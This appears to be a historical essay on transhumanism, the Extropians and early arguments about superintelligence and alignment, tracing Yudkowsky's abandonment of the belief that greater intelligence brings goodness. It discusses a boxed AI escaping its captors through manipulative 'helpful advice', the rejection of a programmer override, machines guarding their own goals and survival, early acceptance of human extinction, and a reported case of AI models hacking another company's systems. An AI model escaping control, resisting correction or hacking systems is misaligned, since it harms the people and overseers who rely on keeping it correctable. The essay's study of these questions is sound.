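# Transhumanist ideas in early thinking about superintelligence and AI alignment

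## Transhumanism and the groups that first debated superintelligence

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of body and mind. Many of the first people to work on making a superintelligent machine safe held this view. They defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. They wanted someone to build one because they expected it to end death, scarcity and much else. The problem they worked on is now called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or people generally, intend and value. They argued about it on mailing lists, in a small magazine and in institutes with very little money, years before most universities or companies took an interest.

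Nick Bostrom (2005), a philosopher who helped to organise the transhumanist movement, called transhumanism loosely defined. Max More, who gave the modern movement its name, wrote in 1990 of philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. A later, more concrete statement, which dozens of transhumanists helped to draft, called for widely available technologies to eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. More discusses both definitions in the opening chapter of More and Vita-More (2013), *The Transhumanist Reader*, and suggests two readings of the word. Read as "trans-humanism", it continues the humanism of the Enlightenment, with its trust in reason, science and progress in this life, while "transhuman-ism" goes beyond humanism. Humanists hoped to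 improve people through education and culture, but transhumanists propose to change human biology. The most extreme outcome they envisage is the posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed any present human's.

### The main hopes

The most immediate hope was cryonics, which means cooling a dead person's body, or only the head, to a very low temperature so that future medicine might repair and revive it. No one has revived a person preserved this way. Cryonicists hoped that molecular nanotechnology would do the repairs. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this technology, in which machines would build objects atom by atom, and its admirers expected it to bring both material abundance and new weapons.

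Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person continues there. The case for it usually rests on functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state such as a belief or desire is defined by its causal relations to the senses, other mental states and behaviour. If functionalism is right, a mind needs a physical basis, but not necessarily a biological one. More suggests that the same mind and personality might persist if a person's neurons were replaced bit by bit with synthetic parts that supported the same thinking. A copy made all at once raises the further question of whether it is the same person or only a similar one, and transhumanists argued about theories of personal identity for decades.

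Superintelligence differed somewhat from the other transhumanist hopes, because a mind smarter than any human could perhaps work out the remaining inventions by itself. Not every transhumanist in the 1990s made it their priority. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew some of the people involved, wrote that More cared mainly about life extension and the roboticist Hans Moravec about robots, while the young Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to create a computer smarter than people and let it solve the other problems.

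### Forerunners

Transhumanists later named many earlier thinkers as precursors. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox philosopher, wanted humanity to use science to abolish death and then bring back everyone who had ever died. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies and people with longer lives and greater intelligence.

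In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), the biologist Julian Huxley proposed "transhumanism" as the name of a new belief. He thought humanity had become responsible for evolution on earth without asking to be, and could not refuse the responsibility. His programme consisted of better education, better towns, techniques of spiritual development and a population policy that would favour the quality of people over their number (Huxley was a committed eugenicist). He wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", not of replacing the species, and so meant much less by the word than More did in 1990. More says that he coined the word independently and that Huxley's use of it came to light years later. This is More's own recollection of a matter in which he has a stake, but the two texts differ enough to make it plausible.

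The American Robert Ettinger, whom cryonicists regard as the father of their practice, argued for freezing the dead in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964) and used the word "transhuman" in *Man into Superman* (1972). Drexler set out his ideas about nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and imagined a robot surgeon transferring a human mind into a computer.

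A reading list gives some evidence of which of these people influenced the movement. More (1996) appended to *The Extropian Principles* a list of several dozen books that expressed his circle's ideas, and marked the first ten as the place to start. Drexler and Moravec are among the ten, along with the free-market anarchist David Friedman and the novelist Ayn Rand. Ettinger comes further down, and Fedorov, Bernal and Huxley are absent. People in the movement may still have read the absent authors, but its recommended reading was mostly recent and American, and covered markets as much as technology.

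### I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion

The argument that mattered most for later thinking about AI came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the paper's famous passage:

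1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

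The argument depends mostly on the step from 3 to 4. By definition, the machine is a better designer than any human, but it does not follow that each new improvement will come as easily as the one before, and an explosion needs something like that. If improvements became harder faster than the machines became cleverer, progress would slow down, and Good gives no reason in the passage to think this would not happen.

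In the proviso in step 5, Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it. They would therefore need its cooperation before they knew how to control it, so its docility would have to come from somewhere else, presumably from the way they had built it. Much of the later work on alignment concerns how to secure that initial cooperation.

Good (1962) thought it desirable to have eventually only one superintelligent machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. In 1970 he proposed an association to discuss the implications of machine superintelligence and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but nobody founded one in time. Most of the people who eventually took up the discussion would have disliked the idea of UN control.

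### The Foresight Institute and the Extropians

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology. A circle of programmers and futurists had already formed nearby around Project Xanadu, an early attempt at a worldwide hypertext system. Robin Hanson, later an economist, joined the circle after moving to California in 1984 and read *Engines of Creation* in draft. Its members discussed AI, nanotechnology and cryonics as parts of one future.

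Max More arrived from England a few years later. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford under his original name, Max O'Connor, and Goertzel reports that he was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. At the University of Southern California he met another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow and coined the word "extropy" as a loose opposite of entropy. In the late summer of 1988 they published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy*. It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space, uploading and alternative social systems. The magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997.

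The magazine's readers became a movement. More and Bell set up the Extropy Institute and, in 1991, the Extropians email list, which soon carried far more of the discussion than the magazine did. A series of conferences called Extro followed. Moravec gave the keynote at the first, and Drexler also spoke. When The Observer (1995) ran a cover story about the Extropians, they had their own T-shirts, a special handshake, a dictionary of invented words and a habit of taking optimistic new surnames.

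The people who were there do not always agree about dates. Natasha Vita-More (2006), in *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*, put the institute's founding in 1990. James Hughes (2002), a sociologist on the movement's left wing, put it in 1992 in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*. More gives 1994 for the start of the conferences and, elsewhere in the same chapter, 1995 for the first one. These differences matter little in themselves, but they are a reason to treat accounts of the early years with caution. Subscribers had agreed to keep the list's early messages private, and the public archive begins only in 1996. For the five years before that, historians have to rely on the magazine, journalists and memory. The record is much fuller from 1996, with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

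The archive shows how little the members had settled. More posted his principles to the list in July 1996, partly because many newer subscribers might never have read them, and members immediately began to dispute them. In the thread *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), More wanted to broaden the appeal of extropian ideas. Hanson replied that he wanted to find out what the members had in common, and that he would not help spread an idea most of them turned out not to care for. Another member, Kurt Rongey, thought that if More had invented the word "extropian", its definition was his until he gave it up. The principles are therefore good evidence of what More believed, but weaker evidence of what everyone on the list believed.

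### Why the Extropians distrusted government

More posted version 2.6 of the principles, which had five headings. Under "boundless expansion" he called for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and endless growth into the universe. "Self-transformation" covered moral, intellectual and physical improvement. "Dynamic optimism" meant a hopefulness that makes people act, which he contrasted with faith. "Intelligent technology" meant using science to overcome the limits of biology and culture. The last heading, "spontaneous order", was the political one. More preferred arrangements that grow out of many people's free choices, such as markets, to ones that somebody plans and imposes.

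More supported this with an argument about knowledge, of the kind associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He wrote that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no group of experts can understand and direct a whole society. He also thought that central command reduces the experiment and dissent on which progress depends. He looked forward to a society of "distributed power shared among autonomous agents", and he listed democracy, along with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, among the systems that people were leaving behind.

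The other argument mattered more directly to people who meant to alter their own bodies. Trying an untested drug or implant is risky, and More wanted each person to weigh that risk and answer for the result. A government that rules on what is safe takes that decision away. He rejected coercion even when it was meant to protect the individual or serve the good of the whole, because compulsion weakens the connection between people's choices and what happens to them. For someone who regards ageing as a fatal disease, a regulator who delays a treatment is a threat to life, which helps explain why the language was so heated.

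More's suspicion went beyond governments. He described faith in a better future as confidence that some external force, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", would solve people's problems, and he thought this made people passive and dogmatic. A member of this circle who proposed putting a benevolent machine in charge of everyone's safety would have to justify the idea against this objection.

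Some members also had personal reasons. Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko had left the Soviet Union illegally and thought government was almost entirely evil. Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he had a long, illness-like lack of energy as a child, and that his parents lovingly tried to manage it but only made things worse. He drew the political lesson that well-meaning guardians can do great damage to a person they don't understand.

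Hughes cites a poll of list participants from early 2002 in which 56% called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and another 15% held other views that mostly favoured a minimal state. More than 80% of the respondents were men and more than half were under 30. The respondents were self-selected and Hughes was a critic of the libertarians, but More also recalls that many and perhaps most transhumanists were broadly libertarian until about 2000. In 2000, More rewrote the principles, replaced "spontaneous order" with a milder "open society", and denied that extropianism was a libertarian doctrine. Hughes thought that the books More recommended on economics and society still leaned strongly towards anarcho-capitalism, the view that markets can replace the state.

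### From the Extropians list to Oxford and LessWrong

Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995 while he was a student. In 1998 (Hughes says 1997), he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they intended to be friendlier to academics and open to a wider range of politics. Bostrom, Pearce, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg and several dozen others, including More, wrote its founding declaration. They kept the Extropians' demand for a right to extend one's own mind and body. They also wrote that it would be tragic if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technology, and they extended moral concern to all sentient beings, including artificial intellects. Extinction had not been a popular subject on the Extropians list. Hughes complained that members there generally dismissed catastrophes as easy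 to fix or justified by the rewards.

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had joined the Extropians list as a teenager. On 1 September 1999, in a message titled *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked the list who had founded the Extropy and Foresight Institutes, how many people they had started with and where the first money had come from. He added, "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know", but declined to promise anything. The following year he started his own list, SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Members mainly discussed the singularity, by which they meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history they expected to follow. They took the idea largely from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

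In May 2000, at a Foresight Institute gathering, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation, and in July he founded the Singularity Institute. By 2012 the institute's leadership remembered the May conversation as one about an organisation for AI safety. But Goertzel, writing two months after the founding, described an institute devoted to "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent. He traced it to discussions on Yudkowsky's email list and did not mention safety as its purpose. Goertzel's earlier account deserves more trust on this point, because safety had become the institute's main concern by 2012 and its leaders could easily have read that concern back into its origins.

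The same few people kept turning up in each new group. In 2004 the Singularity Institute took on Bostrom and Foresight's Peterson as advisers. Bostrom became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Sandberg worked with him there. The investor Peter Thiel, who had also posted to the early lists, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in February 2006. Later that year Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published almost daily on reasoning, ethics and AI. LessWrong, a community site that opened in 2009, grew out of his posts. In More and Vita-More, More treats the site as a sign of how preoccupied transhumanists had become with errors of human judgement.

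The Extropy Institute closed after Vita-More announced in May 2006 that its board had reconsidered its future, although the mailing list continued under a new name. One of the institute's two founders later objected, in the newsletter Roots of Progress, to a suggestion that the Extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much. The founder replied that people from the community had created Bitcoin and developed AI and neural nets. The Bitcoin claim has some support, since Bitcoin's inventor cited a scheme for digital money by Wei Dai, a regular on the list. The claim about neural nets is greatly overstated, because researchers had been building them since the 1950s. The archives better support the more modest claim that Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were all arguing with one another about superintelligence in the same place, when there were very few other places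 to do it.

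## The singularity as a goal, and the belief that greater intelligence brings greater goodness

Most people who argued about superintelligence on the early mailing lists called the event they expected "the singularity", but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Yudkowsky later tried to clear up the confusion in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), formerly the Singularity Institute. He separated three ideas and gave each a modest form and a strong one.

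Accelerating change is the idea that technology feeds on itself, so that each century brings more change than the last. The strong form, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technology follows smooth curves and a forecaster can read off the date when AI will arrive. The event horizon is the idea that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything we know. The strong form is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because knowing what those minds would do requires being as smart as they are. The intelligence explosion is Good's idea that smarter minds would design still smarter ones. The strong form is that this happens very fast and ends far above the human level.

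The modest forms fit together well, but the strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends today's curve of computer speed to 2099 is predicting what the strong event horizon claim says can't be predicted, and is also assuming that machines far cleverer than people would improve computers at the same pace as people do. The strong event horizon claim also seems overstated. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can predict that it will win, because the player knows it is built to win. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goals might foresee a good deal about the result even if they couldn't foresee its actions.

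### What an intelligence explosion would need

In a March 2000 letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky explained the arithmetic that had led some people, including him, to speculate half-seriously about infinity. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computing speed would therefore become infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

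Physical limits would stop this long before then. The calculation also counts only the thinking involved in research, but engineers have to build factories and run experiments too. Forethought's later analysis, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, therefore distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip designs, and from one that needs both of these and faster chip production. AI will probably automate the software work first because that doesn't require waiting for new factories.

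Good had given no reason to think that each improvement would come as easily as the one before. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) tried to work out when this would happen. An AI's intelligence depends on its computing power and how efficiently its program uses it, and a more intelligent AI can make its program more efficient. To simplify his account, let k be the further gain in intelligence that each unit of gain makes possible, though nobody had measured anything like it. If k stays at ½, one unit of improvement leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units in all, and progress stops there. If k stays at 1 or more, the AI keeps improving until it meets some other limit.

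Max More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly lead to anything much smarter. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with human understanding would also have a computer's speed, like a chess champion who could check a million moves in an instant. He expected progress to stall below the human level, while the AI still could not understand its own design, and then to shoot past that level. He also gave a good argument for More's side, which was that all humans are about equally intelligent on the scale he had in mind, so perhaps minds in general get stuck there. He answered that people have never been able to rewire their own brains, so their history is no guide to a program that can rewrite itself. This removes one reason to expect a stall at the human level, but it gives no reason to expect k to be large. He called the work a series of educated guesses and conceded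 that More could be right.

### Vinge's forecast

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. AI was one of four routes he described. The other three were that large computer networks might "wake up", that people might become superhuman through close connection with computers, and that biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

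He thought no one could prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a government that banned the work would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. He allowed that the singularity might be impossible. In that case, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because the designs would become too complex for engineers to handle.

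Vinge also considered how people might control such a machine, and his objections have held up better than his predicted dates. Drexler had suggested locking it up and examining its results before using them. Vinge compared this to locking a person in a house, with captors who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. For each year the prisoner spent thinking, the captors would experience about half a minute, and within a few years the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would lead to escape. The other method was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Alignment researchers now call this loss of capability an alignment tax, and they still worry that competing companies will not accept it.

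Vinge did not recommend the singularity. He thought it might kill everyone, or that the new minds might treat people as people treat animals, and he admitted that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. He had hoped that improving human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but by the last part of *The Coming Technological Singularity* he was no longer sure, because humans evolved to compete to the death and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. He thought people still had some freedom to choose the starting conditions, but he did not know which choice would help.

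### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky came across the idea of the singularity in a book of Vinge's stories. He recalled in a 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that he had agreed at once and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." On 1 January 2000 he announced a long document on how to achieve it, in an email titled *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000).

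In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Volunteers would develop the basic program in the open, as others had developed the Linux operating system. The program would first help programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. An industry would then form around it and supply money, labour and computing power, and eventually the Singularitarians would run the final program on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky guessed that they needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he declared much of the plan obsolete because he now hoped that a small private team could do the work.

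Yudkowsky estimated that if work continued at the current pace, molecular nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, because he thought nanotechnological weapons would lack the features that made owners of nuclear weapons reluctant to use them. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years early to precede nanotechnology. He ruled out uploading as an alternative because no one could bring it forward by thirty years.

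Much depended on this war, but Yudkowsky admitted that he could not work out how nanotechnology would develop at each stage or how governments would respond. He relied on a few papers and a discussion on the Extropians list, and wrote that the outcome would be a "madhouse".

Yudkowsky's method for choosing between plans was to multiply the probability of each possible future by its value and add up the results. In one of his illustrations, a first action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the singularity, while an alternative has a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of the singularity. If the singularity is worth 1, the war is worth −v and everything else is worth nothing, the first action scores 0.5 − 0.3v and the alternative scores 0.45 − 0.2v, so the alternative is better whenever v is more than ½. Yudkowsky said that he never did the arithmetic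 himself and used only rules of thumb drawn from it, the most important of which was to avoid losing permanently.

But the example gives every singularity the same value. He did the same in the plan, where he defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. By that definition, a superintelligence that killed every human and survived would not be a failure. He wrote that people were in no position "to be picky, at all," about what kind of singularity they got. If he had given a bad singularity a separate value, having ten fewer years to prepare would have counted against hurrying, and the case for hurrying would have been much weaker.

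### The Singularitarian Principles

The same month, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out what he thought people working for the singularity had in common. The word "Singularitarian" had earlier meant anyone who expected a singularity. He reserved it for people who thought creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and who worked to do so. They had to regard the singularity as a natural event that technology would bring about, even if they also had religious hopes for it. They also had to want it for everyone, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind.

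He gave an argument for haste that did not depend on his dates. He argued that any species that survives long enough will build either a superintelligence or a weapon that can destroy the species, and that people can choose only which comes first. A superintelligence, unlike a weapon, could at least have a conscience. Delay would not change the choice, and people would keep dying of old age in the meantime. Enforcing a delay would also require coercion, which would drive the work underground, probably to terrorists or rogue states. He concluded that humanity's best chance was to create the singularity as fast as possible.

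The weak point is the claim that delay would change nothing. A superintelligence can have a conscience, but it won't necessarily have one. If someone has to work out how to give it one, delay would allow more time to do so, which could be very valuable.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for pursuing this plan instead of trying to slow down nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to worse people, and that politicians who regulated nanotechnology would soon regulate AI as well. He also thought futurists would waste their effort sabotaging one another's favourite technologies, and he did not trust himself or any other human to know which ones to suppress. He openly traced these attitudes to the anarcho-capitalism of earlier transhumanists.

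In the same discussion he asked what would follow if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He called this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction, and thought that it "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share". Dying while creating something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He did not want this outcome and much preferred what he called Apotheosis, in which every human being could grow forever. He also expected any Singularitarian who accepted the extermination of humanity to accept dying with everyone else. Elsewhere he suggested that if superintelligences did break people up for spare atoms, the superintelligences might be right, and that people would agree if they were wise enough to understand why.

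Yudkowsky did not say what would make the new minds "better", apart from their intelligence. He seems to have felt no need to, because he expected such minds to know what was good and to act on it.

### Why safety looked unnecessary

He had held some version of this belief for years. In a message of December 1996 he proposed to program AIs correctly, give them "ethics instead of emotion" and let them loose. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a post of 2008, he reconstructed the argument with which he had tried to prove, in 1997, that building a superintelligence was right:

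1. Either life has a meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every action has the same value, so this possibility can't favour one action over another.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to find out for thousands of years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
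5. A superintelligence could solve it, and would then do what was right.
6. So people should build one.

Yudkowsky thought this also answered the objection that the machine might kill everyone. He reasoned that if extermination was right, no one should object to it, and if nothing was right or wrong, no one had grounds to object.

The second step is mathematically sound. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected value of an action is p times its value in that case, plus (1 − p) times a number that is the same for every action, so the second term never changes which action is best. The first step, however, leaves out a third possibility. Human extinction may be bad by standards that people hold and would endorse after any amount of thought, even though no argument would make an arbitrary machine share those standards. This possibility does affect which action is best, because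 some actions would then be far worse than others, and building a superintelligence that does not care about people may be the worst of all.

Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 version from memory and warned that he did not trust it, but his writings from the time support most of it. In *Singularity Analysis* he wrote that the possibility of a meaningless life cancels out of such calculations, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He thought an AI that kept redesigning itself would drop its arbitrary goals and keep those it could justify, because justified goals survive scrutiny. But he was less certain than he later made himself sound. He estimated an 85% chance that, for AIs humans could design, there was a point beyond which logical goals were certain to win. He had also realised that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms", and said he did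 not have the vaguest idea whether a superintelligence would value people.

Even in its strongest form, the belief that greater intelligence brings greater goodness implied only that whatever happened would be right, not that anyone would survive. Someone who believed this had little reason to spend years making a machine safe.

### The coin flip

The consequences became clear in March 2000, when Yudkowsky argued with a list member called den Otter. Den Otter wanted to upload himself before anyone built a powerful AI, so that he would never be at its mercy. Yudkowsky began his reply of 13 March with what they agreed on. Both men considered an AI's motives "a coinflip", so it might be nice or might wipe people out. They also thought that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. Neither knew whether such a mind would develop goals of its own or keep the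 ones it started with.

Yudkowsky wanted to go ahead anyway. He believed that a mind sufficiently more intelligent than present humans could see which moral decisions are objectively correct, through reasoning that anyone smart enough would accept. He denied that this meant obeying whoever was cleverest. If objective goals existed, he thought, den Otter would also come to share them after uploading himself and becoming intelligent enough, so it hardly mattered which mind became superintelligent first. If they did not exist, the AI would fall back on its programmers' suggestions, and he meant to suggest a superintelligent guardian that would protect everyone. He thought waiting would only allow more people to die or a war to start.

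Den Otter objected that the AI might change its mind, or that a simple glitch might have the same effect. Yudkowsky offered to take full responsibility for estimating the chance of a glitch. He had considered letting the programmers override the AI, but decided that the public anxiety this would cause outweighed the danger of having no override. He had also considered an AI that would pause before it became clever enough to discover an objective morality, so that people could enjoy about two million subjective years first. He rejected this because the AI would reason, correctly in his view, that it ought to improve itself a little further and find out whether the pause was right.

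In the same message, though, he made two points that would later count against his own view. He agreed that almost any goal gives a mind a reason to survive, since it has to exist to pursue the goal. But he said survival as a final goal was as arbitrary as "green" or "purple". If so, a mind could reason perfectly well and still aim at something worthless, unless a moral truth existed and could motivate it.

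### How the premise collapsed

Yudkowsky abandoned the premise gradually. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a summary of another of his 2008 posts, he first considered Friendly AI as a contingency plan. This let him ask what to do if he was wrong about morality without having to admit that he was, which made it easier for him to reconsider.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) then treated benevolence as something designers have to produce. He analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, and which differences designers could decide. Whether a superhuman mind would help or harm the world became a separate question from how to build one. When he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit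 more complicated". He still thought the old view was probably true, but he no longer knew whether a super-ethical mind would show what humans call kindness.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the real break with his earlier thinking to late 2002. He recalled looking back at his 1997 proposals and seeing that they would have killed everyone, if they were coherent enough to do anything. Until then he had accepted the risk of failure in theory without really believing in it. He concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code, which was embarrassing to say among people who respected only working programs.

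He also came to see where the old argument had gone wrong. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he wrote that he had expected a superintelligence to discover morality by some procedure, but he could not write that procedure himself and had avoided asking where the machine would get it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he gave a more general reply. A mind is a physical system, and it accepts an argument when some part of it changes state. For any such system, one could build a nearly identical one that responds differently to the same argument, so no argument, however good, persuades every possible mind. Moral truths may still exist, but a truth can't by itself guarantee that every mind will act on it.

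Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disputed the lesson about stopping in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that researchers who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful people would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that building AI sooner was pointless unless one knew the plan would turn out well. Safety-minded researchers at AI companies still disagree about this. Legg's argument is strongest if somebody reckless is certain to go ahead anyway, but it also gives every careful group a reason to hurry.

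### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom gave the new view its standard name, the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have far more of this skill than any human and use it only to make paperclips. The thesis has minor exceptions, since a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal.

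The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely a bad one is. That depends on how people build it and whether they can give it the goals they intend. But the thesis does remove the reason to expect good goals to appear by themselves. Bostrom added the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their present goals. That last tendency weakens Yudkowsky's idea that arbitrary goals would fade as a mind grew smarter. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that it will make fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to protect the goal.

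An agent could pursue a great many goals more easily with the atoms and energy people depend on, and comparatively few goals require people to flourish. Even a 50 percent chance of a good outcome therefore seems optimistic without some reason to think that designers are fairly good at giving an agent the goals they intend.

### Who still defends the premise

Moral realists, who think that some moral statements are true whatever anyone believes, can make a better case than Yudkowsky did in 1997 that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. Suppose it is true that suffering is bad. A general intelligence can learn truths in fields that nobody prepared it for, and it would be odd if ethics were an exception. Humans are a precedent. Evolution shaped them to leave descendants, yet they used the resulting ability to reason to do abstract mathematics and to condemn cruelty that may have helped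 their ancestors. On some accounts of reason, most famously Kant's, a being that recognises a moral requirement but has no motivation to obey it is to that extent irrational.

A critic can grant nearly all of this and dispute only the last step, from knowing what is right to doing it. If full rationality includes caring about moral truth, then a machine can lack full rationality and still be brilliant at planning, which is what makes it dangerous. The human precedent is also weaker than it looks, because humans started with affection for their children and sympathy for their companions, and reason helped them extend these feelings to strangers. Someone would have to give a machine a comparable starting point. Moral realism may well be true, but it does not establish that greater intelligence brings greater goodness, as the young Yudkowsky wanted it to.

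Vinge mentioned a different reason for hope, the "Meta-Golden Rule," which he credited from memory to Good. Under this rule, each mind treats its inferiors as it would like its superiors to treat it. A superintelligence might follow the rule out of prudence, in case it ever met something greater. Vinge liked the idea but said most of his friends did not believe it, and he found it hard to explain what the superior mind would gain.

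Other people defend building superintelligence without promising that it will be good to humans. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and was content for them to inherit the future. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought that building godlike machines might be worth the risk of human extinction, and predicted a terrible war between supporters and opponents of building them. Effective accelerationists, whose online movement began in 2022, want AI to develop as fast as possible, and some of the movement's founders profess no special loyalty to biological life. Refusing to value only one's own species has some appeal. Most people would agree that a future full of happy and curious minds could be good even if none of them were human.

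The orthogonality thesis is as strong an objection to this view as to the old one. A machine that replaced humanity might fill the galaxy with something that nobody, human or otherwise, has any reason to value, and the machine might not even be conscious. Anyone who wants worthy successors has to work out how to make them worthy, which is also an alignment problem. The only way to avoid that problem is to hold that intelligence or growth is good in itself, whatever it is used for, and few people would still hold this after considering a superintelligence that only makes paperclips.

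Experience up to 2026 gives little support to the old premise that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A believer could reply that these models are not yet intelligent enough to recognize moral truth. Yudkowsky said only that the necessary level of intelligence was higher than ours, so nobody can test the claim without first building the dangerous machine.

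### How the forecasts fared by late 2026

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before 2001 | Wrong |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky: target for a seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology at the pace of 2000 | Even odds by about 2010 | Nobody has built it |
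| Yudkowsky: AI at the pace of 2000 | About 2020 | Too early, but by years, not decades |
| Yudkowsky: uploading at the pace of 2000 | About 2040 | Still open |

Vinge's record is the best of these. His thirty years ran out in 2023 without a superintelligence, but his wider window runs to 2030, and few people in 2026 would call a date before then absurd. He was not dogmatic about the prediction. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, the list of writings on his university page, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

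Yudkowsky's largest mistake was about the order of events. He expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI unless people hurried AI along, and this was his main reason for haste. AI became powerful while molecular nanotechnology remained a proposal, so the two were never in the race that the *Plan* described. He also thought that a mind would need a great deal of brilliant hand-written code, but companies built today's systems by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data. He was more accurate about programming, writing in 2000 that source code was AI's natural domain and that helping programmers would be its first great commercial use. By 2026, one of the leading AI companies was leaving most of its programming to its own model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

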